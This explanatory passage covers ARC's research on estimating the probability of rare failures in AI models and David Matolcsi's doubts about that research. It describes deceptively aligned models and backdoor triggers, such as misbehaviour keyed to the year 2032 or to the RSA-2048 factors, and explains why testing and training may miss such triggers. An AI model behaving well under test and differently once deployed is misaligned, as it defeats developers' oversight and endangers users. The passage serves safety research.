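- A deployed model may handle far more inputs than its developers can test, and some failures would be unacceptable even once.
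- Inputs may change after release, through attacks or otherwise, and make a rare failure common.
- A model could be deceptively aligned, which means that it behaves well in training but would behave differently once its input showed that it had been deployed.

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, Hilton (2025) illustrates the third situation with a model that misbehaves only if its input indicates that the year is 2032. A tester could write fake news articles from 2032, but one implausible detail might give them away. Hilton suggests randomising the details that the tester can't predict, such as the president's name. Even then, none of the sampled articles might be convincing, but a method that examined the model's internals might find three signals that occur separately and would together trigger the misbehaviour.

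A developer could train the model to lower the estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this would mean training on the failing texts that the sampler found, which developers already do. An estimate based on the model's internals could let developers train against failures that nobody has found.

David Matolcsi, who worked on this research at ARC, doubts that it can succeed. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he calls the problem "extremely hard, potentially impossible". One of his arguments is that the failure rate can depend on whether properties of the input are independent. Suppose a model fails only when a message has three properties, and each appears in 2 of 10,000 test messages. If the properties are independent, all three occur together 8 times in a trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correct rate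 depends on what people write, and the model's weights may not contain that information.

According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself "knows" about such correlations. He considers this standard reasonable but says that, after a year at ARC, he still can't explain what it means. He also doubts that any method could estimate how often a chatbot, given ten random words, would write at least 100 words and end with a particular threat, because there are too many unlikely ways to reach that ending.

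His hardest case is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any input distribution that a tester could write down would give the correct factors an extremely small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the failure probability would therefore be almost zero, and training to reduce it would probably leave the trigger in place. The estimate would be accurate for the tester's distribution but would not measure the risk from somebody who had the factors.

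Hilton's talk offers a partial answer. A tester might be able to describe a distribution without being able to sample from it, such as all inputs that SHA-256 maps to a long string of zeros. An estimation method that works from the model's internals might still be able to use that description. This could help with the RSA-2048 trigger if the tester thought to include texts with the correct factors, but a deliberately hidden trigger could be anything. Matolcsi says ARC acknowledges the problem and he knows of no proposed solution.

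The experiments so far support Matolcsi's doubts about the ambitious version of the project. QLD did worse than both importance samplers on small models with simple inputs and single-token outputs, which he describes as a negative result for ARC's approach. He is more hopeful about using much simpler estimates as a training signal, where the estimate needs to fall when the model improves but doesn't need to be exact.

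ARC has since turned to simpler networks with random weights. Hilton describes its working conjecture, the "matching sampling principle": if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well. Proving this would not by itself solve the problem of hidden triggers, because random sampling can't detect them. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the wider research programme "an ambitious bet".
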